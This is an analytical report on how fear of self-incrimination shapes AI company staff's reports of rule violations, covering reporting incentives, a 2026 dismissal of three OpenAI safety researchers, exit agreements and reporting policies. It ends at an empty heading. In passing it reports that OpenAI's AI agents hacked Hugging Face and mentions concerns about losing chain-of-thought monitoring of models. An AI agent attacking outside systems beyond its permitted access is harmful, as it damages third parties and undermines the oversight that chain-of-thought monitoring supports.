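# How fear of self-incrimination affects what AI company staff report about rule violations

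## How fear of self-incrimination changes what gets reported

Self-incrimination, in the broad sense used here, means giving information that an employer, a claimant or a prosecutor can use against the person who gives it. AI companies have internal rules for testing and releasing their systems, and employees and contractors who know that someone broke a rule often know because they took part. A report from someone who took part is a self-report, and a report from someone who only saw the violation is a bystander report. Self-reporters have more to lose, so some stay quiet or tell less than they know. The silencing effect is the loss or softening of true reports because people fear the consequences of making them.

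What staff report also matters outside the companies, because regulators and the public see little of what happens inside. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, notes that most information about developers' practices is what developers choose to disclose. Employees add to it only in exceptional circumstances.

Suppose an engineer works at a company whose release rules require a test of whether a new model will help users write malicious software. The launch is two days away and an earlier version passed, so the engineer skips the test. Two months later, the engineer reads customer complaints and realises that the test would have caught a serious fault. If the engineer speaks up, the company can repair the model and look for other skipped tests, but the engineer may lose their job within days.

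### Three separate fears

The engineer may fear punishment for the violation, such as dismissal for skipping the test, or a lawsuit or prosecution if the release harmed someone. The engineer may also fear retaliation, which is punishment for reporting, such as a demotion, a hostile manager or a bad reference. Reporting can also bring liability for breaching confidentiality, because a useful report tends to contain test results, internal messages or details of an unreleased product, and employment contracts commonly forbid staff to share them. A colleague who only watched the engineer skip the test has reason to fear retaliation and a confidentiality claim, but not punishment for the violation.

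Most whistleblower protection deals with retaliation. Bommasani and colleagues define it as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing. Whether an employer breaks such a ban depends on its reason for acting. If an engineer reports having skipped a test, the company breaks the ban by dismissing the engineer for the report, but not by dismissing the engineer for skipping the test if it would have done the same had an auditor found out.

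OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines retaliation as adverse action against people for using their rights under the policy, or action intended to discourage them or others from raising concerns. It also lists intentional violations of the company's rules on the safe development, testing or use of AI as misconduct. Investigators take their findings to managers, who decide any discipline. The main text doesn't offer a reduced penalty to people who report their own breach. An engineer who reported skipping a test would therefore be promised protection from punishment for the report, but not for skipping the test.

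There is a case for still penalizing staff for violations they report themselves. If a report removed the penalty, staff could break a rule, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and confess just before an auditor found out. But in practice, punishment for the violation is hard to distinguish from punishment for reporting it. An employer that resents a self-report can cite the violation as its reason and use the report as proof.

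US financial regulators openly decline to promise whistleblowers immunity. The SEC, which polices US securities markets and pays rewards to whistleblowers, has a rule headed "No amnesty" under which it may still bring a case against a whistleblower over that person's own conduct, though it will take cooperation into account. The parallel rule for commodities markets, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, also gives whistleblowers no immunity from prosecution. Both rules concern financial violations, not AI safety tests. The constitutional right against self-incrimination does not stop private employers from asking questions and acting on the answers, because it restrains only governments. Aviation staff have more protection, since the FAA's *Business Rules* bar the US aviation regulator from using reports to a confidential safety scheme in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or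 crimes.

Whether a report breaches confidentiality depends largely on who receives it. The SEC forbids anyone from enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, with an exception for some lawyer-client information. OpenAI tells staff that they may always report to outside authorities without notifying the company, but it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. Bommasani and colleagues point out that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol may be dangerous and still break no law, and that many whistleblower statutes protect only reports of lawbreaking. Staff also cannot always enforce a company's own promises in court. AIWI, which advises insiders at AI companies, warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly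 state them and the employment contract does not disclaim them.

There is some evidence on how common these fears are, but it comes from whistleblowers in general. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Fear of retaliation was present in at least 13 cases. Fear of legal consequences was present in at least five, and in another 13 it was unclear. The paper treats legal consequences as one category, so the figures do not separate fear of prosecution for the original wrongdoing from fear of prosecution for the disclosure. All 30 people did report, so the sample excludes anyone whom fear stopped altogether, which probably makes the fears look rarer than they are.

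### The price of speaking

A little algebra shows how the three fears combine. Let F be the penalty for the violation and p the chance that it comes to light without the engineer's help. Let r and c be the expected costs of retaliation and of a confidentiality claim. An engineer who stays silent expects to lose pF. One who self-reports, with no discount for candour, loses F for certain and expects to lose r and c as well. The extra cost of speaking is

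(1 − p)F + r + c.

For a bystander it is only r + c.

A perfectly effective ban on retaliation reduces r to zero but leaves (1 − p)F unchanged. If F is equivalent to a year's salary and p is 10%, the engineer still gives up the equivalent of nine-tenths of a year's salary by speaking, not counting any confidentiality claim. Some people may value a clear conscience that much, but not everyone will. The formula leaves out conscience, the strain of keeping a secret, and people's poor judgment of their own chances of getting caught.

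A lower penalty for those who come forward would change the calculation. Leniency is a promise to waive or reduce the penalty for a violation that the violator reports, and immunity is the full waiver. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement and found two gains. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. In the notation above, and setting r and c aside, a self-interested engineer will report if the certain penalty is pF or less. Someone who dislikes risk would accept a slightly higher penalty to avoid the uncertainty. Under full immunity, the engineer gains pF by reporting.

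### What a count of reports can show

Suppose the company now adds up the reports it received this year. The total follows from a simple identity:

reports = people involved × reporting rate.

The number of reports equals the number of people involved times the reporting rate. "People involved" means everyone who took part in a breach or saw one, and the reporting rate is the share of them who report. This is true by definition as long as each person makes at most one report and all the reports are true; repeats and false accusations would have to be counted separately. The formula is mainly useful as a reminder that only the number of reports is known, and you can't tell from that number alone whether a company has few violations or many that go unreported. Fifteen reports could come from 30 people, half of whom reported, or from 300 people, 95% of whom said nothing.

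This example uses invented numbers. At one company, 100 people know of breaches, of whom 60 took part and 40 were bystanders. Only 5% of the participants report what they know, compared with 30% of the bystanders. The company then introduces leniency, which raises the participants' reporting rate to 40% and does not change the bystanders' rate.

| | People | Rate before | Reports before | Rate after | Reports after |
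|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 5% | 3 | 40% | 24 |
| Bystanders | 40 | 30% | 12 | 30% | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 15% | 15 | 36% | 36 |

Reports rise 2.4 times even though no new violations occur, and the participants' share of them rises from 20% to 67%. A board member who saw only the totals, and assumed that 15% of people who know of a breach still report it, would conclude that 240 people now know of one, when the true figure is still 100.

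The number of reports can even move in the wrong direction. If the company introduced leniency in a year when it also halved its violations, leaving 30 participants and 20 bystanders, it would receive 18 reports, three more than before. If it instead threatened harsher penalties and frightened every participant into silence, it would receive 12, and the drop of a fifth could be mistaken for progress.

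The mix of reports is some evidence, because a plain increase in violations would leave participants' share of reports at 20%. It is not conclusive, since 480 participants and 40 bystanders reporting at the old rates would also produce 24 self-reports and 12 bystander reports. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a second source of information, such as company records or a survey designed to conceal each person's answer.

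In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited press reports that GPT-4 was part of a 2022 test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee's report and questions from the press. A count of admitted breaches would have risen from zero to one only after that reversal, when the test was already over.

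Requiring reports does not stop people from withholding them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggest that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours, which shield reporters from penalties, or other incentives. That evidence comes from medicine and concerns reports of harm more than confessions of rule-breaking. If people fail to report adverse reactions even when the law requires it, there is little reason to expect them to report their own violations fully.

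### Which violations go missing

The reporting rates in the invented example also determine how likely a breach is to be reported at all. If one participant is the only person who knows of it, the chance is 5%. With three participants and no bystanders, it is about 14%. With one participant and four bystanders, it is 77%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which is generous, since colleagues talk and often wait for one another to act.

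Violations known only to participants are therefore the most likely to go unreported. They also tend to have a low p, the chance of discovery without a report, which brings the expected loss from confessing closer to the whole of F. Examples include an engineer who is the only person to know that a test wasn't run, a contractor who copies answers when the job is to write original training data, and a pair of researchers who quietly drop an unfavourable result. A launch that goes ahead in front of a whole department without the required sign-off is much harder to hide. Leniency at the rates in the table would raise the chance of hearing about a breach known to one participant from 5% to 40%, but would raise it only from 77% to 86% for the breach with four bystanders.

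Reported cases are thus a skewed sample of all cases, and anyone who studies only the reports will tend to think that violations happen around other people. Of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, between 20% and 33% were complicit in the wrongdoing. The figure is a range because the researchers could not classify some cases. Some participants therefore do come forward, but the sample can't be used to calculate how often they do, because nobody knows how many complicit people in the same organisations kept quiet.

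### Reports that arrive altered

Fear also changes the reports that people do make, mostly in ways that a count will miss. For example, a participant may put off a report for months, without ever deciding against it, because the matter might never come up. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 67% of people made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is fairly prompt, but the figure combines complicit and innocent reporters and leaves out anyone who was still waiting. Late reports also distort the record of when violations happened. If a March breach isn't reported until December, the spring looks cleaner than it was, and the most recent months look cleanest because late reports about them haven't arrived yet.

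A frightened participant may also report on time but vaguely. The engineer could write that there might be gaps in release testing, which is true but admits nothing specific. OpenAI warns staff that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. Because the company's definition of misconduct covers *intentional* violations of its AI policies, the engineer also has a reason to describe a choice as an oversight. A company that believed this version might add a reminder to its checklist, when in fact the engineer skipped the test because the launch date left no time for it.

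People who report a violation may also shift blame onto others. When the SEC sets a reward, it may reduce the amount according to the whistleblower's own role in the violation, and it excludes penalties that rest substantially on conduct the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. These rules keep people from profiting from a fraud they started, but they also give participants a motive to cast someone else as the instigator. The rules don't show how often participants do this, and the SEC discourages it by denying any reward to people who knowingly lie in their submissions.

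Some people confess only to what others have already found. An engineer who hears that auditors are going through the March logs may own up to the March test and leave out the ones from April and May. Because p for the March test is now close to 1, (1 − p)F is close to zero. Confessing therefore adds almost nothing to the engineer's expected penalty, and the auditors learn almost nothing from it. The SEC looks for this pattern when it judges whether a whistleblower delayed unreasonably, considering whether the person knew the facts but spoke only after learning of an inquiry.

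### Anonymous and confidential reports

Companies and regulators often respond to these fears by offering anonymity or confidentiality, which people easily confuse. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but promises not to tell others. Confidentiality therefore depends on that promise, which usually has exceptions. The SEC, for instance, must generally protect a whistleblower's identity, but it may reveal that identity when a court case requires disclosure to the defendant, and it may share the information with the Department of Justice and other authorities.

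Staff who report anonymously don't have to trust the recipient to be discreet. OpenAI runs a reporting line that accepts anonymous reports and says that it has no access to metadata that would identify the sender. Such a line can hide where a report came from, but not what the report itself reveals about its author.

Suppose that five people knew about the skipped test, the engineer and four colleagues, and one of them reports it anonymously. Even in a company of 2,000 employees, a manager who knows who was in the room has only five candidates. With no other clues, each has a 20% chance of being the sender. If the report mentions a chart that only two of them saw, the chance rises to 50% for each of those two. Investigators often need such details, so a reporter who removes them to stay anonymous risks sending a report too vague to pursue. The manager may also suspect the wrong person. A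 manager who believed the 5% and 30% reporting rates from the earlier example would put the chance that the engineer sent the report at about 3%, and the chance for each colleague at about 24%. Any of those colleagues might then suffer retaliation for a report they never made.

Anonymous reporting has a further weakness for self-reporters, because it hides who reported the violation but not who committed it. If an engineer skips a test and anonymously reports that nobody ran it, the company will look up whose job it was, and the engineer will face the same penalty whether or not anyone works out who sent the report.

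Only four of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied tried to stay anonymous, and two of those four were later identified. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate of exposure, and the researchers think that lists of famous whistleblowers under-represent anonymous ones. They mention complicity as one possible reason for not staying anonymous, since a person who took part in the wrongdoing may want to clear their name, which is hard to do anonymously. Rewards and leniency are also hard to obtain anonymously. The SEC accepts anonymous submissions through a lawyer, but it pays an award only after the whistleblower has disclosed their identity and the agency has verified it.

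## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after an inquiry into a suspected leak. The company accuses them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. Wang's case matters most here because it involves a self-report. She says she told OpenAI, under her own name, about a mistake she had made in a mailbox, and that OpenAI then dismissed her over that mailbox. OpenAI says access to the mailbox was not the problem, but it has not said publicly what was.

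### From a news article to three dismissals

All three had pressed for more caution in developing AI. Wang had signed a letter in which more than a thousand AI company employees called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. Both men feared that newer designs would reveal less of these notes. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, while it investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face in July.

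The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", but within weeks the company told staff it was investigating a leak, and its security team called in several people, including the three researchers.

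The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, and was also helping METR with its inquiry. Some of the researchers had set their chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

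Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the first news of the dismissals by saying that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers, as Common Dreams reported in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI had not yet named the researchers or described the information.

On 8 October the three published an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It agreed about monitoring and outside auditors but stood by the dismissals. In the reply, which the Financial Express reproduced, OpenAI claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust"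 beyond what the researchers had described. The company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

### The mistake Wang reported

Wang says that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, nearly a year before her dismissal, she asked the IT department to remove her access. IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, making them impossible to tell apart. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says that she told the executive immediately, asked IT again to remove her access, and did not share the contents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece whose authors help AI whistleblowers, says that she reported the mistake within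 minutes.

She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI may have objected to how Wang used the access, or to something unrelated that she has left out or doesn't know about. The word "repeatedly" is also ambiguous. A phone that combines two inboxes contacts both whenever it checks for mail, so a server log could show many accesses by someone who knowingly opened only one message. It could also show someone opening dozens of messages, which would make her version of events less credible. OpenAI has published no such logs.

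If OpenAI dismissed Wang for the single mistake she reported, she may have lost her job because she was honest, and the company did not show the forgiveness it promises. If investigators found other violations that she had not reported, OpenAI could have forgiven the mistake and still dismissed her. The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext for punishing their safety work. If they are right, Wang's report may have given OpenAI part of that pretext.

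The Journal places both the email and the phone inspections in September but does not say which came first. The order matters because a report made before anyone was investigating would be stronger evidence of good faith than one made after the security team had started to question staff. Silence also might not have protected her, since the executive might have noticed that someone had opened the message.

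OpenAI's denial that it dismisses people for raising concerns does not really address this case, because an employee who admits to opening the wrong email is not raising a safety concern. The promise to forgive good-faith mistakes is more relevant, but OpenAI did not say who decides whether a mistake was made in good faith or whether prompt reporting counts in the employee's favour.

### Korbak, Balesni and their outside contacts

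Balesni had written a proposal that AI companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent it to Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and he had removed company secrets. In NPR's report, published by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, he says OpenAI told him on the exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

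Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had spent months warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. He gave the Journal a slightly fuller version of OpenAI's explanation, which was that he had broken trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He had used both Signal and OpenAI's internal Slack to talk to Greenblatt.

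OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, which implies that it was one reason. The company told NPR that all three researchers had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not say which violations it attributed to each researcher.

Permission to talk to someone does not necessarily cover every app or subject, so Balesni and Korbak could have had approval to talk to their contacts and still have broken a rule. But the researchers say OpenAI was developing its procedures for the Hugging Face inquiry while the work was under way. If so, staff may have had trouble knowing what was allowed, and people can't report a violation if they don't know they committed it.

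Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Once the messages are deleted, investigators cannot check what the researchers wrote, and the researchers cannot use them to prove their innocence. Other employees who want to ask an outsider for advice before reporting something now face an awkward choice, because investigators may ask to read any messages they keep and may treat deletion as suspicious.

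### Reports of fear among colleagues

The researchers wrote in their open letter that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak later told the Journal that colleagues were telling the dismissed researchers they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

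This is second-hand testimony from people in a dispute with the company. Korbak did not say how many colleagues he had heard from, and those who contact a dismissed friend may be more worried than other staff. Some people also report violations despite being afraid, so fear among staff does not establish that they stayed silent.

The lack of named witnesses doesn't count for much against the claim, since frightened employees have reason to stay anonymous. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observed that OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals at all. Their silence could be a sign of fear, but it could also reflect loyalty, legal advice or ignorance of the facts. In November, he suggested in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the dismissals might further discourage staff from sharing information with newly appointed outside assessors, which is a plausible prediction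 but not an observation.

OpenAI's evidence to the contrary is no better. The company says that staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms, but it gives no figures either. Both sides agree that staff could speak freely before the dismissals, but they disagree about whether that changed in October. The researchers wrote that they used to be able to disagree openly, and Korbak had once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

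The colleagues reportedly fear criticising the company and talking to outsiders. Korbak did not describe anyone hiding their own mistake because of what happened to Wang, so any effect on self-reports is an inference from the incentives staff now face.

### How an unexplained dismissal could deter self-reports

Wang had reported a mistake, campaigned for slower development and, according to OpenAI, broken information rules more than once. Her colleagues cannot tell which of these led OpenAI to dismiss her, so each has to guess how risky it would be to do what she did.

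The guess can affect whether an employee reports a mistake. Suppose an employee opens a confidential file by accident and thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will discover this on its own and dismiss them for hiding it. Before October, they put the chance of dismissal after an honest report at 2%, so reporting was the safer choice.

After the dismissals, the employee thinks there is a 25% chance that OpenAI punished Wang for the mistake she reported. If it did, they put their own risk from reporting at 40%. If it didn't, the risk is still 2%. The overall risk from reporting is now

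0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 2% = 11.5%.

Staying silent is now slightly safer than reporting. Reporting is safer only while the employee's suspicion is below about 21%. If OpenAI convincingly explained that it dismissed Wang for some other offence, and the suspicion fell to 3%, the risk from reporting would drop to about 3.1% and the employee would do better to report. The choice depends on the employee's beliefs about why Wang was dismissed, not the true reason, so even an entirely justified dismissal could deter honest reports if nobody explained it.

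The phone inspections could have the opposite effect. Staff who see how far the company will go to investigate a leak may expect it to discover more of their mistakes even if they don't report them. If the employee raised their estimate of the chance of discovery from 10% to 15%, reporting would again be the better choice, even with an 11.5% risk of dismissal. This would apply mainly to mistakes that leave an electronic trail. An engineer who quietly skipped a safety test has less reason to expect a phone search to reveal it.

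Explaining a dismissal also has drawbacks. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and Mowshowitz accepts that a company with good reasons might face legal, ethical and practical obstacles to sharing them. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what information they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says OpenAI told him exactly which act had led to his dismissal, and Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse. A company that came to the same conclusion would explain less the next time, and its remaining staff would have to guess more about the reasons for a dismissal.

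### Evidence that could settle the dispute

People outside the dispute cannot tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI dismissed Wang because of her self-report, whether any of the three leaked secrets, or whether their criticism played a part in the dismissals.

All three were prominent critics, but that is only weak evidence of a pretext. Safety researchers who work with outsiders are probably more likely than other staff to criticise the company, and they have more opportunities to break rules on sharing information. Even a company that punished only real violations could therefore dismiss a disproportionate number of critics. A fairer test would compare the three with other employees whom the investigators questioned. If OpenAI disclosed how many of those employees had used Signal with outsiders, and how many of them it had dismissed, the public could see whether less critical staff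 had received milder treatment for the same conduct.

In Wang's case, the most useful facts would be the rule OpenAI says she broke, the date of her report, and the date investigators first learned about the mailbox. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the researchers with any specific concerns. The researchers' consent would remove some of the privacy objection, but OpenAI would still have to protect the executive's correspondence and its own technical secrets. An independent reviewer could read the file and publish only a finding.

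*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 29 October to ask for part of this information. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers. The lawmakers complained that an earlier reply from OpenAI had left out two employees' warnings, made months before the Hugging Face hack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests.

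On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its safeguards and the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The case could reveal more about OpenAI's internal practices, though perhaps not about the dismissals, since the state is claiming unfair competition and public nuisance, not wrongful dismissal. An employee who took part in the disputed tests might now worry that an internal confession could become evidence in court.

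A full explanation of the dismissals would not show whether staff have become less likely to report their own mistakes. OpenAI could find out by comparing self-reports with an independent record of the mistakes. Accidental access to files and mailboxes would suit this well because servers usually log it. If staff reported 20 accidents a month before the inquiry and 10 afterwards, while the logs showed 40 a month throughout, the reporting rate would have fallen from 50% to 25%. But if IT had removed old permissions and cut the accidents from 40 to 20 a month, the rate would have stayed at 50%.

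The earlier period would have to end before the phone inspections in September, since fear may have started to spread then. OpenAI would also need to count named and anonymous reports separately, because frightened staff might switch from named to anonymous reports without changing the total. Figures from another AI company would help distinguish the effect of the dismissals from the effects of the security incidents and political pressure in the same months. The comparison would be imperfect, because that company's staff will have read about the dismissals too.

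## Exit agreements and internal reporting policies at AI companies

An employment contract can make reporting a violation riskier, while a company's reporting policy can make it safer. Much of what the public knows about such contracts at AI companies dates from May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned from the company. Former employees would not discuss why the two had left. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) traced this silence to an agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff to sign.

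### OpenAI's exit agreements

The agreement combined a nondisclosure clause, which protects confidential information, with a non-disparagement clause, which bars criticism and can apply even to true statements that reveal no secrets. OpenAI's non-disparagement clause lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Former employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. Piper estimated that this was likely worth millions of dollars per person. Nondisclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but they do not usually put vested equity at risk.

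Some people had little time to decide. Vox later reviewed two cases in which the long and complex termination documents expired after seven days.

Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time of AGI, meaning AI that is generally as capable as people. He refused to sign the exit agreement and confirmed publicly that this had meant giving up his equity, which Piper thought would probably have become a huge sum.

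OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company said this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about it and should have. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents with his signature suggested otherwise. The signature shows that the terms reached him, though executives do sign long documents without reading every clause.

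On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that the release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a story carried by NBC Los Angeles, that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner.

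The promise should have covered Kokotajlo too, so he may have kept the equity he thought he had given up. Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, as it says, the threat could still have strongly discouraged people from speaking, because they had to decide whether to speak before they knew if the company would carry it out. Not everyone stayed silent. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture six days before the company withdrew the terms, though it is unclear whether he had signed them.

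In June, current and former AI company employees published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, quotes the letter's argument that staff are among the few people who can hold these companies accountable to the public. The signatories wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. This is a demanding condition, because employees would have to be able to check that the system hides their identity without relying on the company's word.

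In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. Luskin (2024), writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, called the contracts illegal and claimed that they blocked employees from taking safety concerns to federal authorities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported that the complaint covered employment and nondisclosure agreements as well as exit papers. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the terms appeared to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator, while OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such reports. Even if the clauses were unenforceable, they could have deterred employees who didn't know that.

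### How a contract turns a report into a violation

Suppose an engineer saw a colleague skip a safety test and, having since left the company, wants to describe it in public. She holds vested equity worth $2 million and thinks there is a 25% chance that the company will cancel it if she speaks. Her expected loss from speaking is $500,000, even though she broke no rule while she worked there. Reporting her colleague's violation would breach her exit agreement, and a report with her name on it would be proof of the breach.

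In one respect, she has less reason to speak up than the colleague who skipped the test. He might be caught, which gives him some reason to confess first, but she would break her exit agreement only by speaking, so silence is completely safe for her. An offer of leniency for skipped tests would not help her either, because it would not cover breaking the agreement.

Former employees should normally be less afraid to speak than current staff, since a company can't demote or dismiss people who have left. OpenAI regained some of its power over former employees by tying their equity to silence.

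Because signatories could not mention the agreement, outsiders also had no reason to suspect that it was keeping former staff silent. For example, if 50 people leave a company, 25 of them have serious safety complaints, and 40% of those 25 would normally speak up, the public would hear from ten. If the agreement cuts that rate to 4%, the public hears from one. An observer who did not know about the agreement, and still assumed a 40% rate, would conclude that only two or three of the 50 had complaints.

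OpenAI has given up the general practice, but Meta continues to enforce a similar clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. Meta claims that her critical memoir broke a non-disparagement agreement she signed on leaving. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, records that an emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. Each breach could cost her $50,000. Her case is not about AI safety, but it shows anyone who leaves Meta's AI teams after signing similar terms how those terms can be enforced.

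### OpenAI's reporting policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, first published in October 2024, grew from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026. In the first version, OpenAI (2024) directed staff to managers, HR, the legal department or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. The company has since added other recipients for reports, including its security investigators, and put its Compliance team in charge of the process. Compliance can exchange messages with anonymous reporters through the hotline.

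The change from Legal to Compliance matters to staff whose reports would incriminate them. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. Legal remains one of the reporting channels, and AIWI found no assurance that OpenAI would refrain from claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report. If an engineer confessed to a company lawyer, the company might therefore be able to use the confession against him but withhold the record of it when he sued for retaliation.

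OpenAI divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Investigators look into misconduct, which can lead to discipline. For a safety concern, Compliance asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation. A skipped safety test could fall under either heading. One of OpenAI's examples of a safety concern is noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, but an intentional breach of a safety policy is misconduct. An engineer who skipped a test would rather report it as a safety concern, but no rule in the policy stops Compliance from giving that report to the investigators.

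The definition of retaliation has another gap because it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which could cover a poor review given to an employee who confessed. OpenAI also lists improper system access and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and both were part of the dispute over the October 2026 dismissals.

The main policy does not list former employees, whom the exit agreements silenced, among the people it covers. They appear only in an appendix for the European Union, which also notes that EU law may protect a disclosure to the press in limited cases, for example if a company and a regulator have both failed to act in time. The rest of the policy offers no protection for going to a journalist.

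### What contractors have to do

OpenAI's policy covers contractors, whom it calls its extended workforce. But in a footnote, OpenAI asks them to report first to their own employer if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate".

That instruction applies to many self-reports by contractors. For example, if a worker at an outside firm is supposed to write original training data but copies some of it, the worker should confess to the firm, because no OpenAI employee took part. The firm can end the worker's assignment, and it has a reason not to tell OpenAI, which may blame it for the bad data. If 20% of such workers confessed and their firms passed on half of the confessions, OpenAI would hear of only 10% of the cases. The policy thus makes it easier for contractors to report OpenAI's staff than to report themselves, because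 they can report a violation by an OpenAI employee directly to OpenAI.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

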